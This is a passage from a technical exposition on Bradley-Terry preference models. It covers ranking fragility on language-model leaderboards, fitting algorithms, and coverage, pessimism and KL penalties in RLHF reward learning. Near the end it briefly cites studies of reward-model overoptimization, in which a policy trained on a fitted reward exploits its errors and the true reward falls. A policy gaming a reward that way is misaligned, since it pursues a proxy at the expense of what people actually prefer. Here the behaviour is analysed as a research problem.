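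The first term is the standard error √R_ij, enlarged so that the bound can hold for all pairs at once. The second term accounts for the loss not being exactly quadratic. The proof takes one Newton step from the true scores, which gives an estimate whose errors are linear in the label noise and have variance exactly R_ij. It then bounds the distance from this estimate to the actual minimum of the loss.

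The remainder can be larger than the noise. Suppose labelers compare two reference options with each of the other d − 2 options L times, and compare no other pairs. If the references have scores log 2 and −log 2 and the others have score 0, Han and colleagues show that the estimated gap between the references has a standard error of about 3/√((d − 2)L) and is too large by about 3/(4L). With L = 50 and d = 5,002, the standard error is 0.006 and the bias is 0.015, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true gap only about 30% of the time. More options would reduce the noise but not the bias, since each new option adds another score to estimate from only 100 comparisons. The normal approximation is safe when λ₂²R_ij grows faster than (log d)⁴, which it does not do here.

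For random designs, let p_min be the smallest probability with which any pair enters the data. The conditions that make a finite fit likely, a bounded κ and d·p_min growing faster than (log d)², also ensure that the largest error over all pairs is at most of order

√(log d / (d·p_min)) + (log d)² / (d·p_min),

which goes to zero. A random graph with equal probabilities needs d·p of about log d just to be connected, so the requirement is only slightly more than a logarithmic factor above that minimum. The other probabilities can be as large as we like, so a few very popular options do no harm.

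According to Han and colleagues, earlier theorems on the largest error were more restrictive. Some required all pairs to have the same probability, while others limited the ratio between the most and least compared options or required conditions on the graph that are hard to check. In the example with two reference options, the new theorem requires L to grow faster than (log d)². One earlier theorem requires L of order (log d)³, even with a new, easier way to check its condition, and another requires d⁴(log d)².

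### Rankings and extra features

The Hessian for a ranking is also a weighted sum over pairs, so each ranking adds edges between all the options it contains. Shah and colleagues show that if people pick the best of m options, for a fixed m, the best possible rate is still d²/n and only the constants change.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, study a Plackett-Luce model in which each racehorse has its own free score plus a linear effect of features such as its past results. A connected graph is then not enough to determine the scores and feature effects. A horse's birthplace never changes, so the free score absorbs its effect. The weather is the same for every horse in a race, so its effect cancels. If at most s features matter, they prove that the data determine the scores and feature effects if and only if the graph is connected and any 2s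 features remain linearly independent after we remove the part that free scores could reproduce. The number is 2s because two solutions with s features each can involve up to 2s different features.

### Leaderboards of language models

Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models, ranks the models by their Bradley-Terry scores. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the ranking. Trying all subsets is impossible, so they used a first-order approximation to estimate each vote's influence on a score difference, then removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to check the result. In a historical dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place,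 ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

A near-tie is a more likely explanation than weak connectivity. GPT-4-1106-preview had taken part in more matchups than any other model, and GPT-4-0125-preview also had a sizable number. The circuit analogy suggests a near-tie because removing one vote can move the estimated gap between i and j by at most about R_ij. To first order, removing a vote between options k and l changes that gap by the voltage difference between k and l, multiplied by the fitted probability of the opposite outcome, and no voltage difference exceeds R_ij.

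Suppose each of the two leaders has 2,000 votes with an average curvature weight of 0.2. In a well-connected graph, R_ij is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of their total weights, 1/400 + 1/400 = 0.005, so the standard error of the gap is 0.07. Removing two votes can move the gap by at most 0.01, a seventh of a standard error, so if it changes the order, the leaders were practically tied. With only ten votes each, R_ij would be about 1, and removing two votes could reverse a gap of up to two standard errors.

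Huang and colleagues also find that rankings are more fragile when the scores are closer. Their most robust dataset was MT-bench, where changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. They suggest that this is because of its expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions. These may have helped, but a clear lead of GPT-4 over Claude-v1 would be enough to explain it. For a given pattern of comparisons, R_ij shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the share of votes that must be removed to close a gap depends mainly on the size of the gap. Rankings can also be fragile when there are no annotators, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

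Ranking by confidence intervals doesn't remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where one model was alone at the top by this method but lost that position when they removed a small fraction of the votes, as can happen with any rule that has a sharp cutoff. Huang and colleagues recommend better prompts, more careful annotation and asking voters how confident they are, which could make real differences easier to see. Near-ties are hard to separate just by collecting more votes of the same kind. With the weights assumed above, it would take about 400,000 votes for each model to show that a gap of 0.01 is two standard errors from zero.

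## Algorithms for the fit, and what sets their speed

Except in special cases, no formula gives the scores that minimize the loss, so programs start from a guess and improve it step by step. To compare the methods, consider a small dataset in which A beats B in three of four comparisons, B beats C in three of four, and A never meets C. The best-fitting strengths, π = e^r, are in the ratio 9:3:1, because this gives both compared pairs their observed odds of 3 to 1.

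### Zermelo's iteration

Zermelo turned the best-fit condition, that expected wins equal actual wins, into a procedure that multiplies each strength by the ratio of actual to expected wins. If option i has W_i wins and meets option j n_ij times, the rule is

π_i ← π_i · W_i / Σ_j [n_ij π_i / (π_i + π_j)] = W_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (π_i + π_j)].

If A, B and C start with equal strengths, their expected wins are 2, 4 and 2, and their actual wins are 3, 4 and 1. The first sweep therefore gives strengths of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, a ratio of 3:2:1. The second sweep gives 5:2.5:1 and the tenth gives 8.90:2.99:1. Each sweep needs one pass over the pairs that have met.

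A general technique called minorize-maximize (MM) explains why no sweep makes the fit worse. According to Vojnovic and colleagues, Lange and co-authors recognized Zermelo's rule as an MM algorithm in 2000, and Hunter extended the method to ties and rankings in 2004. The log-likelihood is

Σ_i W_i log π_i − Σ_(i<j) n_ij log(π_i + π_j),

and only the second sum ties the strengths together. A logarithm never rises above its tangent line, so if s_ij is the current value of π_i + π_j, then

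log(π_i + π_j) ≤ log s_ij + (π_i + π_j)/s_ij − 1.

Substituting the right-hand side gives a simpler function that never exceeds the log-likelihood and equals it at the current strengths, so increasing it from there raises the log-likelihood by at least as much. Each strength π_i appears only in its own terms, W_i log π_i − π_i Σ_j n_ij/s_ij, and maximizing these gives Zermelo's rule.

In the example, the total loss starts at 5.55, and its minimum is 4.50. The tangent bound guarantees a loss of at most 5.02 after one sweep, and the actual loss is 4.76. The simpler function curves more sharply than the log-likelihood, so the steps are short but never increase the loss.

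### Newman's variant

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, regroups the same condition into a different rule. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j,

π_i ← Σ_j [w_ij π_j / (π_i + π_j)] / Σ_j [w_ji / (π_i + π_j)].

This update multiplies the strength π_i by a ratio. The numerator is the sum, over i's wins, of the probability that i would have lost. The formula's denominator, once multiplied by π_i, is the sum, over i's losses, of the probability that i would have won.

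Newman's algorithm updates the options one after another, using each new value at once. Starting from equal strengths of 1, the first sweep raises A to 3 and B to 1.8 and lowers C to 0.6, a ratio of 5:3:1. The second sweep raises A to 5.4 and doesn't change B or C, which makes the ratio exactly 9:3:1. On these data, two sweeps are enough to reach this ratio from any starting strengths.

Both rules take about the same time per sweep, so the one that needs fewer sweeps is faster. Newman counted sweeps until every option's probability of beating an average one was within 10⁻⁶ of its final value. For 50,000 simulated games among 1,000 players, Zermelo's rule took 1,270 sweeps on average and the new rule took 12. For 247,531 judgments of which of two photographed people looked older, the new rule reduced the number of sweeps from 911 to 22 and the running time from over eight minutes to 11 seconds.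 The gain was smallest for American football plays, where the number of sweeps fell from 49 to 15. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) reports that a similar rule for comparisons of more than two options needs roughly 5 to 400 times fewer iterations than the Zermelo-type rule.

Both rules belong to a family with a parameter α ≥ 0:

π_i ← Σ_j [w_ij (απ_i + π_j) / (π_i + π_j)] / Σ_j [(αw_ij + w_ji) / (π_i + π_j)].

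Zermelo's rule is α = 1 and Newman's is α = 0. Newman proves that for every α ≥ 0, updating one strength at a time converges to the best fit whenever a finite one exists. His evidence that α = 0 is fastest is numerical. He also argues that some values of α below 1 must converge faster than Zermelo's rule, but his measure of speed changes one strength while holding all the others at their final values. For A, B and C, this measure gives 0.75 for Zermelo's rule, but the error is multiplied by 0.625 in each sweep. The two numbers differ because an error in one strength also affects the updates of its opponents.

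### Why α = 0 needs sequential updates

Han, Lu and Xu (2026) account for these cross-effects in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*. They calculate a convergence factor, the number by which each sweep eventually multiplies the remaining error. A factor of 0.5 halves the error, and a factor above 1 makes it grow.

When the observed wins equal the model's expected wins, as they do for A, B and C, the new error in each score near the solution is a weighted average of its own old error and its opponents' errors. The parameter α sets the weight on the score's own old error. With Zermelo's rule, A's new error is three quarters of its old error plus a quarter of B's. The convergence factor is 0.625, so each decimal digit of accuracy takes about five sweeps, whether the updates are simultaneous or sequential.

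With α = 0, an option's new error does not depend on its old one. This speeds up sequential updates but can stop simultaneous ones from converging. It does so when the comparison graph is bipartite, meaning that the options form two groups and all comparisons are between the groups. Here B is one group, and A and C are the other. The two groups swap errors in each simultaneous sweep, so the convergence factor is exactly 1.

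The problem doesn't appear with equal starting strengths, because one simultaneous sweep happens to give 9:3:1. If B starts twice as strong as A and C, the estimates alternate forever between 9:1.5:1 and 9:6:1. Sequential updates avoid this because the second group is computed from the first group's updated values.

Han, Lu and Xu measured the factors on simulated data with 500 options, 100 comparisons for each pair that met, and a largest strength about 25 times the smallest.

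| Comparison graph | Zermelo, simultaneous | Zermelo, sequential | α = 0, simultaneous | α = 0, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly connected | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.376 | 0.149 |
| Two clusters | 0.927 | 0.910 | 0.837 | 0.707 |
| Nearly bipartite | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.829 | 0.128 |

On the evenly connected graph, sequential updates take about 14 sweeps per decimal digit with Zermelo's rule and just over one with α = 0. Every method is slower on the two-cluster graph, because relatively few links carry information about how the clusters compare. A dataset of professional tennis matches shows the same pattern, since players from different eras seldom met. Sequential updating lowered the factor at α = 0 by only 6% on the tennis data, compared with 44% on a bipartite dataset of students answering maths problems.

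Simultaneous updates can also diverge. In the paper's example, 20 options form a ring and each option beats only the next one. Zermelo's rule converges on this example, though slowly, but the factor for simultaneous updates at α = 0 exceeds 1. The factor for sequential updates is below 1 for every α ≥ 0 if a finite best fit exists.

The proof that α = 0 is the best choice applies only to bipartite graphs, with wins equal to their expected values and sequential updates that finish one group before starting the other. In a test on a bipartite graph, α = 0 was about 17 times as fast as Zermelo's rule with this update order and 7 times as fast with a random order. With the random order, the convergence factor no longer rose steadily with α. For other graphs, Han, Lu and Xu show only that the region that can contain the relevant eigenvalues shrinks towards 1 as α grows, which suggests slower convergence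 but doesn't prove that α = 0 is optimal.

### Newton's method and gradient descent

Zermelo's and Newman's rules need a separate score for every option. When options share features, changing one parameter changes many margins at once, so programs use derivatives of the whole loss.

Newton's method approximates the loss by a quadratic that has the same gradient g and Hessian H at the current point, then jumps to the quadratic's minimum:

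θ ← θ − H⁻¹g.

If the scores are free, we first fix their common constant so that H has an inverse. Starting from equal strengths, the first step gives strengths in the ratio 7.39:2.72:1, the second gives 8.96:2.99:1, and the third is correct to about five digits. Near the solution, each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

Newton's method can diverge from a bad starting point. If both score gaps start at 4, where the curvature weight is only 0.018, the first step overshoots to −9.1 and the next to around 7,000. Programs prevent this by shortening any step that doesn't lower the loss.

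With n comparisons and d parameters, each step of Newton's method takes on the order of nd² operations to build the Hessian and d³ to solve the resulting equations. According to Newman, the method is typically the fastest choice when there are few options but becomes impractical when there are many. If the comparisons are sparse, most of the Hessian's entries are zero, which specialized solvers can exploit. A linear reward with 4,096 features has a Hessian with 17 million entries, which a computer can handle easily. For a network with seven billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

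Gradient descent uses only the slope:

θ ← θ − ηg,

where η is the step size. A step costs about nd operations for a linear reward, and large networks reduce this by estimating the gradient from a small random batch of comparisons.

| Method | Work per step | Strengths after 2 steps | Strengths after 10 steps | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zermelo | One pass over compared pairs | 5 : 2.5 : 1 | 8.90 : 2.99 : 1 | Free scores |
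| Newman, sequential | One pass over compared pairs | 9 : 3 : 1 | 9 : 3 : 1 | Free scores, many options |
| Newton | About nd² + d³ | 8.96 : 2.99 : 1 | 9 : 3 : 1 | Few options or a modest number of features |
| Gradient descent, η = 1/4 | About nd | 2.4 : 1.5 : 1 | 7.2 : 2.7 : 1 | Many shared features, large networks |

Existing software is divided in the same way. Vojnovic and colleagues list one package that uses Fisher scoring, BradleyTerry2, and two that use MM, BradleyTerryScalable and Choix. Fisher scoring is Newton's method with the Hessian replaced by its average over possible labels. For Bradley-Terry pairs the two methods are the same, because the Hessian doesn't depend on who won.

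### Why weak curvature slows gradient descent

Near the minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ, the slope is λ times the remaining error, so each gradient step with step size η multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. If η exceeds 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, the error grows in the direction of greatest curvature, so that direction limits the step size for all the others. With η = 1/λ_max, the error in a direction with a hundredth of the maximum curvature shrinks by 1% per step and takes about 69 steps to halve.

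For free scores, Vojnovic and colleagues turn this into a bound based on the comparison counts. Let D be the largest number of comparisons that any one option takes part in, and let a be the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph with these counts as edge weights. Both gradient descent and Zermelo's rule get within ε of the minimum loss after a number of steps of order at most

(D/a) log(1/ε).

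The largest curvature, which limits the step size, is at most D/2. The smallest is at least a constant times a, where the constant depends on how far apart the scores are.

For the earlier designs with 360 comparisons among ten options, D/a is 0.9 when labelers compare all pairs, 5.2 for a ring, 9 for a star and 20 for a chain. The star gives fairly precise estimates but a poor ratio, because its central option takes part in every comparison and forces a short step. Newman's sequential rule avoids this problem and solves any star in one sweep if it updates the centre last.

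The bound is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting the number of steps. For A, B and C, it guarantees that gradient descent removes at least 9% of the excess loss per step, but close to the minimum gradient descent actually removes 34%. For Zermelo's rule, the guarantee is 0.9% and the actual figure is 61%.

A weak prior can make the fit much slower. Vojnovic and colleagues illustrate this with the function (x₁ − 1)² + c(x₂ − 1)². If c = 0, any x₂ minimizes it and gradient descent finishes quickly. If c is tiny but positive, x₂ must reach 1, and it moves there slowly. The comparisons don't determine the common level of the scores, so a weak prior gives that level a tiny curvature in the same way. Newman uses a prior equivalent to one extra win and one extra loss for each option against an average opponent. This prior is weak on the football data, which contain more than 2,000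 plays per team, and it raised the number of sweeps Zermelo's rule needed from 49 to 19,200. Vojnovic and colleagues avoid most of this delay by rescaling all the strengths after each step.

### What early stopping leaves behind

After t gradient steps, the estimate has covered a fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

of the distance from its starting value to the best fit along a direction with curvature λ. If training stops early, well-covered directions have already reached the best fit, while thinly covered ones are still close to where they started.

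The earlier quality and length example had 100 comparisons along (1, 1), four along (1, −1), and eigenvalues of 50 and 2. Suppose the best fit is (0.6, −0.2), so people like quality and dislike length. Suppose also that gradient descent starts at zero with step size η = 1/50, and that the loss is quadratic with these eigenvalues. The first step gets the sum of the two parameters right. After ten steps, their difference has covered only 34% of the distance to its best-fit value, and the estimate is (0.33, 0.07). The weight on length is positive, although it is negative in the best fit.

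Despite the error, the average loss at this point is only about 0.0014 above its minimum, so a developer watching the loss curve would probably conclude that training has finished.

Free scores behave the same way. Suppose A and B split 100 comparisons evenly, as do C and D, and the only link between the two pairs is four comparisons between B and C, of which B wins three. The best-fitting gap between B and C is log 3, or 1.10. Starting from equal scores, Zermelo's first sweep multiplies B's strength by 53/52, and after ten sweeps the gap is still only about 0.2. Newton's method reaches a gap of 1.0 in one step because it divides the slope by the curvature.

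Stopping early can improve the estimate. In the quality and length example, the standard error along (1, −1)/√2 is 0.71, so much of the distance to the best fit may be noise. Early stopping acts roughly like a quadratic penalty of strength 1/(ηt) on the distance from the starting point. This can help if the starting point is a sensible guess, but a random starting point carries no information about what people prefer.

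Running the fit from two starting points shows in which directions the estimate still depends on the start. If one run begins with θ₁ − θ₂ = 1 and the other with −1, their values of θ₁ − θ₂ still differ by 1.33 after ten steps, while their values of θ₁ + θ₂ agree.

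## Coverage in feature space, and its effect on the chosen policy

When every option has its own score, an option that nobody compared has no estimate, but with shared features it gets a score anyway. A policy trained on the reward may then choose that option because of its score. Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the fitted parameters for linear rewards, then examine how much reward is lost when the fit is used to choose a policy. They find that a fit can be accurate on almost every pair people compared and still lead to a bad choice, however large the dataset.

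### A bound on the error of the fit

As before, L limits the length of the feature vectors and B limits the length of the true parameters θ* and the fitted parameters θ̂. Write Δ = θ̂ − θ* for the error. The bound measures Δ with the coverage matrix Σ_D:

‖Δ‖_Σ = √(ΔᵀΣ_DΔ).

This is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences of the compared pairs. For pairwise data, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as for split rankings: with probability at least 1 − δ,

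‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ) √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a universal constant and γ is the smallest curvature weight that any pair can have. Shah and colleagues had proved a similar result for free scores.

The proof starts with curvature. The Hessian of the average loss is at least γΣ_D everywhere between θ* and θ̂. If g is the gradient at θ*, then

L(θ̂) ≥ L(θ*) + gᵀΔ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖_Σ².

But θ̂ minimizes the loss, so L(θ̂) ≤ L(θ*), which leaves

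(γ/2)‖Δ‖_Σ ² ≤ −gᵀΔ.

If the gradient at the truth were zero, the error would be zero too, at least in this measure. The next step is therefore to show that g is small. It is an average of n independent terms, each a feature difference multiplied by a label's deviation from its expected value. These deviations average zero and have variance at most 1/4, so gᵀΣ_D⁻¹g is at most d/(4n) on average. A standard concentration inequality turns this into a bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/n that holds with probability 1 − δ. Finally, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

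|gᵀΔ| ≤ √(gᵀΣ_D⁻¹g) · ‖Δ‖_Σ,

and dividing both sides by ‖Δ‖_Σ gives the result. (If Σ_D has no inverse, the pseudo-inverse works, because g never points along a flat direction.)

Let f be the right-hand side of the bound. The parameters θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ ≤ f form an ellipsoid around the fit that contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ. The ellipsoid extends f/√λ from the fit in each direction along an eigenvector of Σ_D with eigenvalue λ. For the earlier quality-and-length data, it is five times as long along (1, −1) as along (1, 1). It is unbounded along a flat direction, because errors in that direction do not change ‖Δ‖_Σ.

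The published lemma replaces Σ_D with Σ_D + λI for some λ > 0, which makes the ellipsoid bounded, and adds λB² under the square root. Along flat directions, the resulting bound comes only from the assumption that both parameter vectors have length at most B.

### How the bound depends on the range of rewards

The factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. The printed lemma gives the exponent as LB, but the proof in the appendix only works with 2LB, as in the earlier formula for γ. With L = 1 and B = 2, this correction raises 1/γ from 9.5 to 57. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/γ², so it rises 35-fold. If people compare whole trajectories of H steps, such as video clips of a robot, the rewards add up over the steps and the exponent becomes 2HLB.

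Much of this factor comes from the proof, which combines the smallest possible curvature with the largest possible label noise. No pair can have both, because the variance of a pair's label equals its curvature weight. In large samples, the error is at most of order √(d/(γn)), so the factor is only 1/√γ, which is 7.5 for L = 1 and B = 2. The smaller exponent in the printed lemma is therefore about right for large samples, although the proof doesn't establish it.

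*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) obtains the milder factor in a bound on policy loss. The proof uses the logistic function's self-concordance, which prevents the curvature from changing abruptly with the margin. The paper argues that the remaining factor is unavoidable when errors are measured in rewards rather than choice probabilities. An option that wins 99.9% of the time scores 6.9 above its rival, while one that wins 99.95% of the time scores 7.6 above. Estimating the score gap well therefore requires a very accurate estimate of the probability.

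*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the unspecified C with explicit constants and removes the λB² term. The new bound still divides by the smallest curvature weight, and it applies only if every eigenvalue of Σ_D is positive, meaning there are no flat directions. With two features, L = 1, B = 2 and 10,000 comparisons, it guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 2.2 with 95% confidence. The large-sample formula gives about 0.11, even if every pair has the smallest possible weight.

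Developers who collect new comparisons during training can do better, because they can choose the rival that each candidate response is compared against. Suppose two candidates score 6 and 8 and the rival scores 0. The candidates beat it 99.75% and 99.97% of the time, and separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 2,500 votes per candidate. Against a rival that scores 7, they win 27% and 73% of the time, so about eight votes per candidate are enough.

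A separate team's paper, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), builds an algorithm on this idea. The algorithm trains the policy against a fixed rival, makes the resulting policy the next rival, and repeats. Even a weak rival helps find a policy whose reward is higher by a constant amount, so about R_max rounds are enough, where R_max is the range of the true reward. Coming within ε of the best reward takes on the order of dR_max⁷/ε² comparisons in total, up to logarithmic factors.

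This is polynomial in R_max, but when R_max is 10, R_max⁷ is ten million, while e^(R_max) is about 22,000. It compares better with some existing bounds, which have much larger exponents. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024), which combines old and new comparisons, has an error bound containing e^(2R_max), so the number of comparisons needed scales with e^(4R_max). The polynomial result requires fresh labels in every round and a reward class that contains the true reward. Its main theorem also assumes that the choice probability is linear in known features, which is different from assuming a linear reward inside a logistic function.

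The researchers also tested the choice of the second response in each pair on an eight-billion-parameter language model, with a reward model in place of human labelers. When that response came from the initial policy, the trained policy's rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds. They improved much more when both responses came from the current policy.

### The coverage coefficient

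To get from parameters to policies, let μ be the average feature vector of the responses that a policy chooses, taken over prompts. Its average reward is θᵀμ, so the fit misjudges that reward by Δᵀμ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this error is at most

‖Δ‖_Σ · √(μᵀΣ_D⁻¹μ).

The second factor is a first version of the coverage coefficient. It is large when the policy's average features point in a direction along which compared pairs rarely differ.

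This version can be infinite for no good reason. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives x = (0, 1) or its negative, so

Σ_D = [0 0; 0 1].

The first feature is the same for both responses, so it can't affect the choice between them, but it makes the first response look uncovered. With λI added to the coverage matrix, that response's coverage coefficient is about 10 for λ = 0.01 and 100 for λ = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 0.

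The solution is to subtract a reference vector v from every feature vector, which doesn't change the ranking of the responses. The coverage coefficient becomes

c(π) = √((μ − v)ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ (μ − v)).

With v = (1, 0), the first response has μ − v = (0, 1) and a coefficient of exactly 1. With many prompts, v can be the average feature vector of a baseline policy on the same prompts. Subtracting it also cancels features that depend only on the prompt. With free scores and a single option as the reference, c(π)² is n times the effective resistance between the chosen option and the reference, computed without the curvature weights.

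### A fitted reward that keeps choosing badly

The greedy policy picks the response with the highest fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues construct four responses, a₁ to a₄, for which this policy never becomes reliable. The true parameters are (−1, 0.1). (The original has a third feature, zero for every response, which only makes the parameters sum to zero.) Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and only one is between a₂ and a₃, however large n is. None involves a₄.

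| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if a₂ beats a₃ | Fitted reward if a₃ beats a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The fitted values are for large n and a length limit of B = 2. The many comparisons between a₁ and a₂ determine the second parameter precisely. The first parameter depends entirely on the single comparison between a₂ and a₃, which a₂ wins with probability σ(−1) = 0.27 although it is worse. If a₂ wins, the fit raises the first parameter until it reaches the length limit, and the greedy policy chooses a₁ instead of a₄, for a loss of 1.0. The expected loss therefore approaches 0.27 as n grows.

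The theorem states a loss of at least 0.1 for every n > 1. Its proof assumes n > 500 and an additional event with probability 1/2. The event isn't necessary, because a win for a₂ over a₃ already puts a₁ above a₄ unless a₁ has won an unusually large share of its comparisons with a₂.

Meanwhile, the error bound holds and the fit seems to improve. In the bad case, the first parameter is wrong by 2.36, but only one of the n comparisons depends on it, so this mistake adds only 0.11 to the root-mean-square error when n = 500. Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The error ‖Δ‖_Σ fell as n grew, but the greedy policy did not improve.

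The only reason larger datasets don't help here is that the design never repeats the comparison between a₂ and a₃. A few dozen more comparisons of that pair would make the mistake rare.

### Choosing by the lowest plausible reward

Pessimism changes how the policy uses the fit and leaves the fit itself alone. Instead of the fitted reward, it maximizes the lowest average reward, relative to v, that any parameters in the ellipsoid would give:

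θ̂ᵀ(μ − v) − f · c(π).

Suppose the ellipsoid contains the truth. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the pessimistic one. The loss of π̂ is the sum of three differences:

- the true value of π* minus its pessimistic value, which is at most 2f · c(π*)
- the pessimistic value of π* minus that of π̂, which is at most zero because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value
- the pessimistic value of π̂ minus its true value, which is at most zero because pessimistic values are underestimates.

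The loss is therefore at most 2f · c(π*), which shrinks like 1/√n if c(π*) stays bounded. The data have to cover only the best policy well, a condition known as single-policy coverage. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

A greedy policy lacks this protection. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) splits the greedy policy's loss into two reward errors, one on the comparison policy's responses and one on the greedy policy's own. The greedy policy chooses responses because their fitted rewards are high, so some of those rewards are likely overestimates.

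In the four-response example, take v = (0, 0), the features of a₃. Then c(a₄) is √(n/(n − 1)), close to 1, and the penalty on a₄ shrinks to zero. For a₁ and a₂ the coefficient is about √n, which cancels the 1/√n in f, so their penalties don't shrink. The pessimistic policy avoids both and eventually chooses a₄.

How soon a₄ overtakes a₃ depends on f. If the penalty is two ordinary standard errors, it takes about 1,600 comparisons. With the explicit constants from *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it takes about 130,000. Until then, the policy chooses a₃ and loses 0.1.

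The result also depends on v. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which in their example belongs to a₂. With v = (1, 0), the penalties on a₁ and a₂ are small, while those on a₃ and a₄ stay large. The pessimistic policy then chooses a₁ or a₂ for every n and loses at least 1.0, compared with an average of 0.27 for the greedy policy. The theorem still holds, but c(a₄) is now about √n, so the guarantee is useless. In effect, a pessimistic policy stays with the reference unless the data show that something else is better, so the reference should be a response or policy that is already acceptable.

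No method can improve on the rate of the pessimistic policy in general. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any method there are problems with c(π*) ≤ Λ on which the loss is at least of order

Λ √(d/n).

The proof of the lower bound uses many prompts, each with a baseline response, a well-studied response and a rarely compared one that is slightly better or worse than the well-studied one. If only 200 of a prompt's 10,000 comparisons involve the rare response, its estimated score has a standard error of about 0.14. No method can then reliably tell whether it is better than the well-studied response if their true scores differ by 0.1. The rewards in this construction have a small range, so the lower bound doesn't show that the exponential factor 1/γ is necessary.

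### When the ellipsoid is in the wrong place

The guarantee may fail if the reward isn't linear, because it depends on the ellipsoid containing the true parameters. Suppose people like longer answers up to a point, so that an answer of length ℓ has reward ℓ − ℓ²/8, but all comparisons are between lengths 1 and 2. A linear fit gives a reward of 0.625 per unit of length. It therefore predicts that an answer of length 10 has a reward 5.0 higher than one of length 2, when its true reward is 4.0 lower. After 10,000 comparisons, a penalty of two standard errors reduces this predicted advantage by only about 0.3. The penalty doesn't account for all the compared answers being short, because the coverage matrix depends only on the differences between their lengths.

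The features themselves may also be wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies systems that infer a hidden state, such as a user's goal, and compute features from that inference. Its bound on the reward error has a statistical part that shrinks with more comparisons, a part due to regularization, and a part due to the inexact model of the hidden state. More comparisons don't reduce the last part. To limit how errors build up over an interaction, the paper assumes that the hidden state's dependence on its past fades quickly enough, which may not hold for a user with a stable goal.

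An incorrect preference model can reverse a choice even with unlimited data. Suppose the true parameters are (1, 0.8) and labelers answer at random 10% of the time, the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed. Comparisons that involve the first feature all have x = (4, 0), with a margin of 4, and the rest have x = (0, 1), with a margin of 0.8. Random answers shrink large fitted margins proportionally more than small ones, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit converges to about (0.66, 0.71). The fitted model ranks a response with features (0, 1) above one with features (1, 0), although the true order is the reverse. Pessimism can't correct this, because the ellipsoid shrinks around the wrong parameters as data accumulate.

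### What pessimism gives up

A pessimistic policy rejects poorly covered responses even when they are good. If the first true parameter in the four-response example is 1 instead of −1, a₁ is the best response, with a reward of 1.1. With v = (0, 0) and enough comparisons, the pessimistic policy still chooses a₄ and loses 1.0 every time. The greedy policy loses that much only when the worse response wins the single comparison, which again happens 27% of the time. If both versions of the problem are equally likely, the average loss is 0.27 for the greedy policy and 0.5 for the pessimistic one.

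The case for pessimism is stronger when many responses are poorly covered, as they are for a language model. Suppose one well-covered response has reward 1, and 1,000 others have reward 0 and independent fitting errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest fitted reward among the 1,000 is usually around 3.2, so the greedy policy picks that response and gets a reward of 0. A penalty of two standard errors would often be too small to prevent this. The radius f is larger because it includes the number of features d, which allows for errors in many directions at once.

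Zhu and colleagues connect the failure of greedy choice to overoptimization, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2022. As training pushed a policy towards higher scores from a reward model, the true reward first rose and then fell.

### How far a KL penalty can replace pessimism

To limit drift, RLHF usually subtracts β times the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, which measures how far apart their response distributions are. Zhu and colleagues say their analysis gives a theoretical reason for such penalties, because the penalties keep the policy close to responses that the data cover.

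The optimal policy under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref · e^(r̂/β).

If the fitted rewards have range R, no response can become more than e^(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. A dataset that covers the reference policy therefore also covers the new policy, up to this factor. For R = 2, the factor is 7.4 at β = 1 but nearly 500 million at β = 0.1, so the coverage guarantee is strong only if the new policy stays close to the reference.

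The penalty also doesn't depend on how many comparisons support a response. Suppose the reference chooses the four responses equally often, the true parameters are the original ones and n is large. The expected loss is then about 0.27 when β is close to zero, 0.40 at β = 1, and 0.55 when β is so large that the policy stays at the reference. No value of β reduces the loss to zero, because the reference chooses a₁ and a₂ half the time. If the reference chose each of them 1% of the time and split the rest equally between a₃ and a₄, the loss at β = 1 would be 0.07.

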